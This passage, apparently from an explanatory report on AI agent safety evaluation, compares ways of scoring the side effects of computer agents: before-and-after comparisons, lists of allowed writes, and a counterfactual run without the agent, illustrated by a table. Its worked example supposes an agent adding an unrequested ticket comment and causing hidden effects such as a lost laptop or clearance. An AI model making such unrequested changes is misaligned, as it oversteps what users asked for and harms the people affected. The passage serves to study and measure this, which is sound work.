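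When Gupta and colleagues showed agents a log of every database change after each action, with old and new values, success on the tasks rose by up to seven times. Without the log, they consistently failed to predict the hidden effects. A penalty based on the agent's own forecasts would therefore miss the lost clearance.

The log compares the world before and after each step, so it can include other people's changes. *EnvOS* (2026) changes the world while an agent is working, sometimes without notice, to test whether the agent acts on outdated information. A plain before-and-after comparison would count those changes as the agent's.

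SafeLife uses a run without the agent, but none of the scoring rules for computer agents described here does. This difference matters when several things happen at once. Suppose an agent makes the assignment a user asked for and adds an unrequested comment to a ticket. A workflow then removes a laptop from the employee, while a colleague edits an unrelated record.

| Change | Before and after | List of allowed writes | Run without the agent |
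|---|---|---|---|
| Requested assignment | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Unrequested comment | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Laptop removed by the workflow | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Colleague's edit | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Only a comparison with a run without the agent counts the lost laptop but not the colleague's edit. Adding a list of permitted changes would also exclude the requested assignment. In a test environment, a designer can make this comparison by copying the system and replaying the colleague's edits in both copies. In a working company, the colleague may respond to what the agent does, and nobody can replay the day without the agent.
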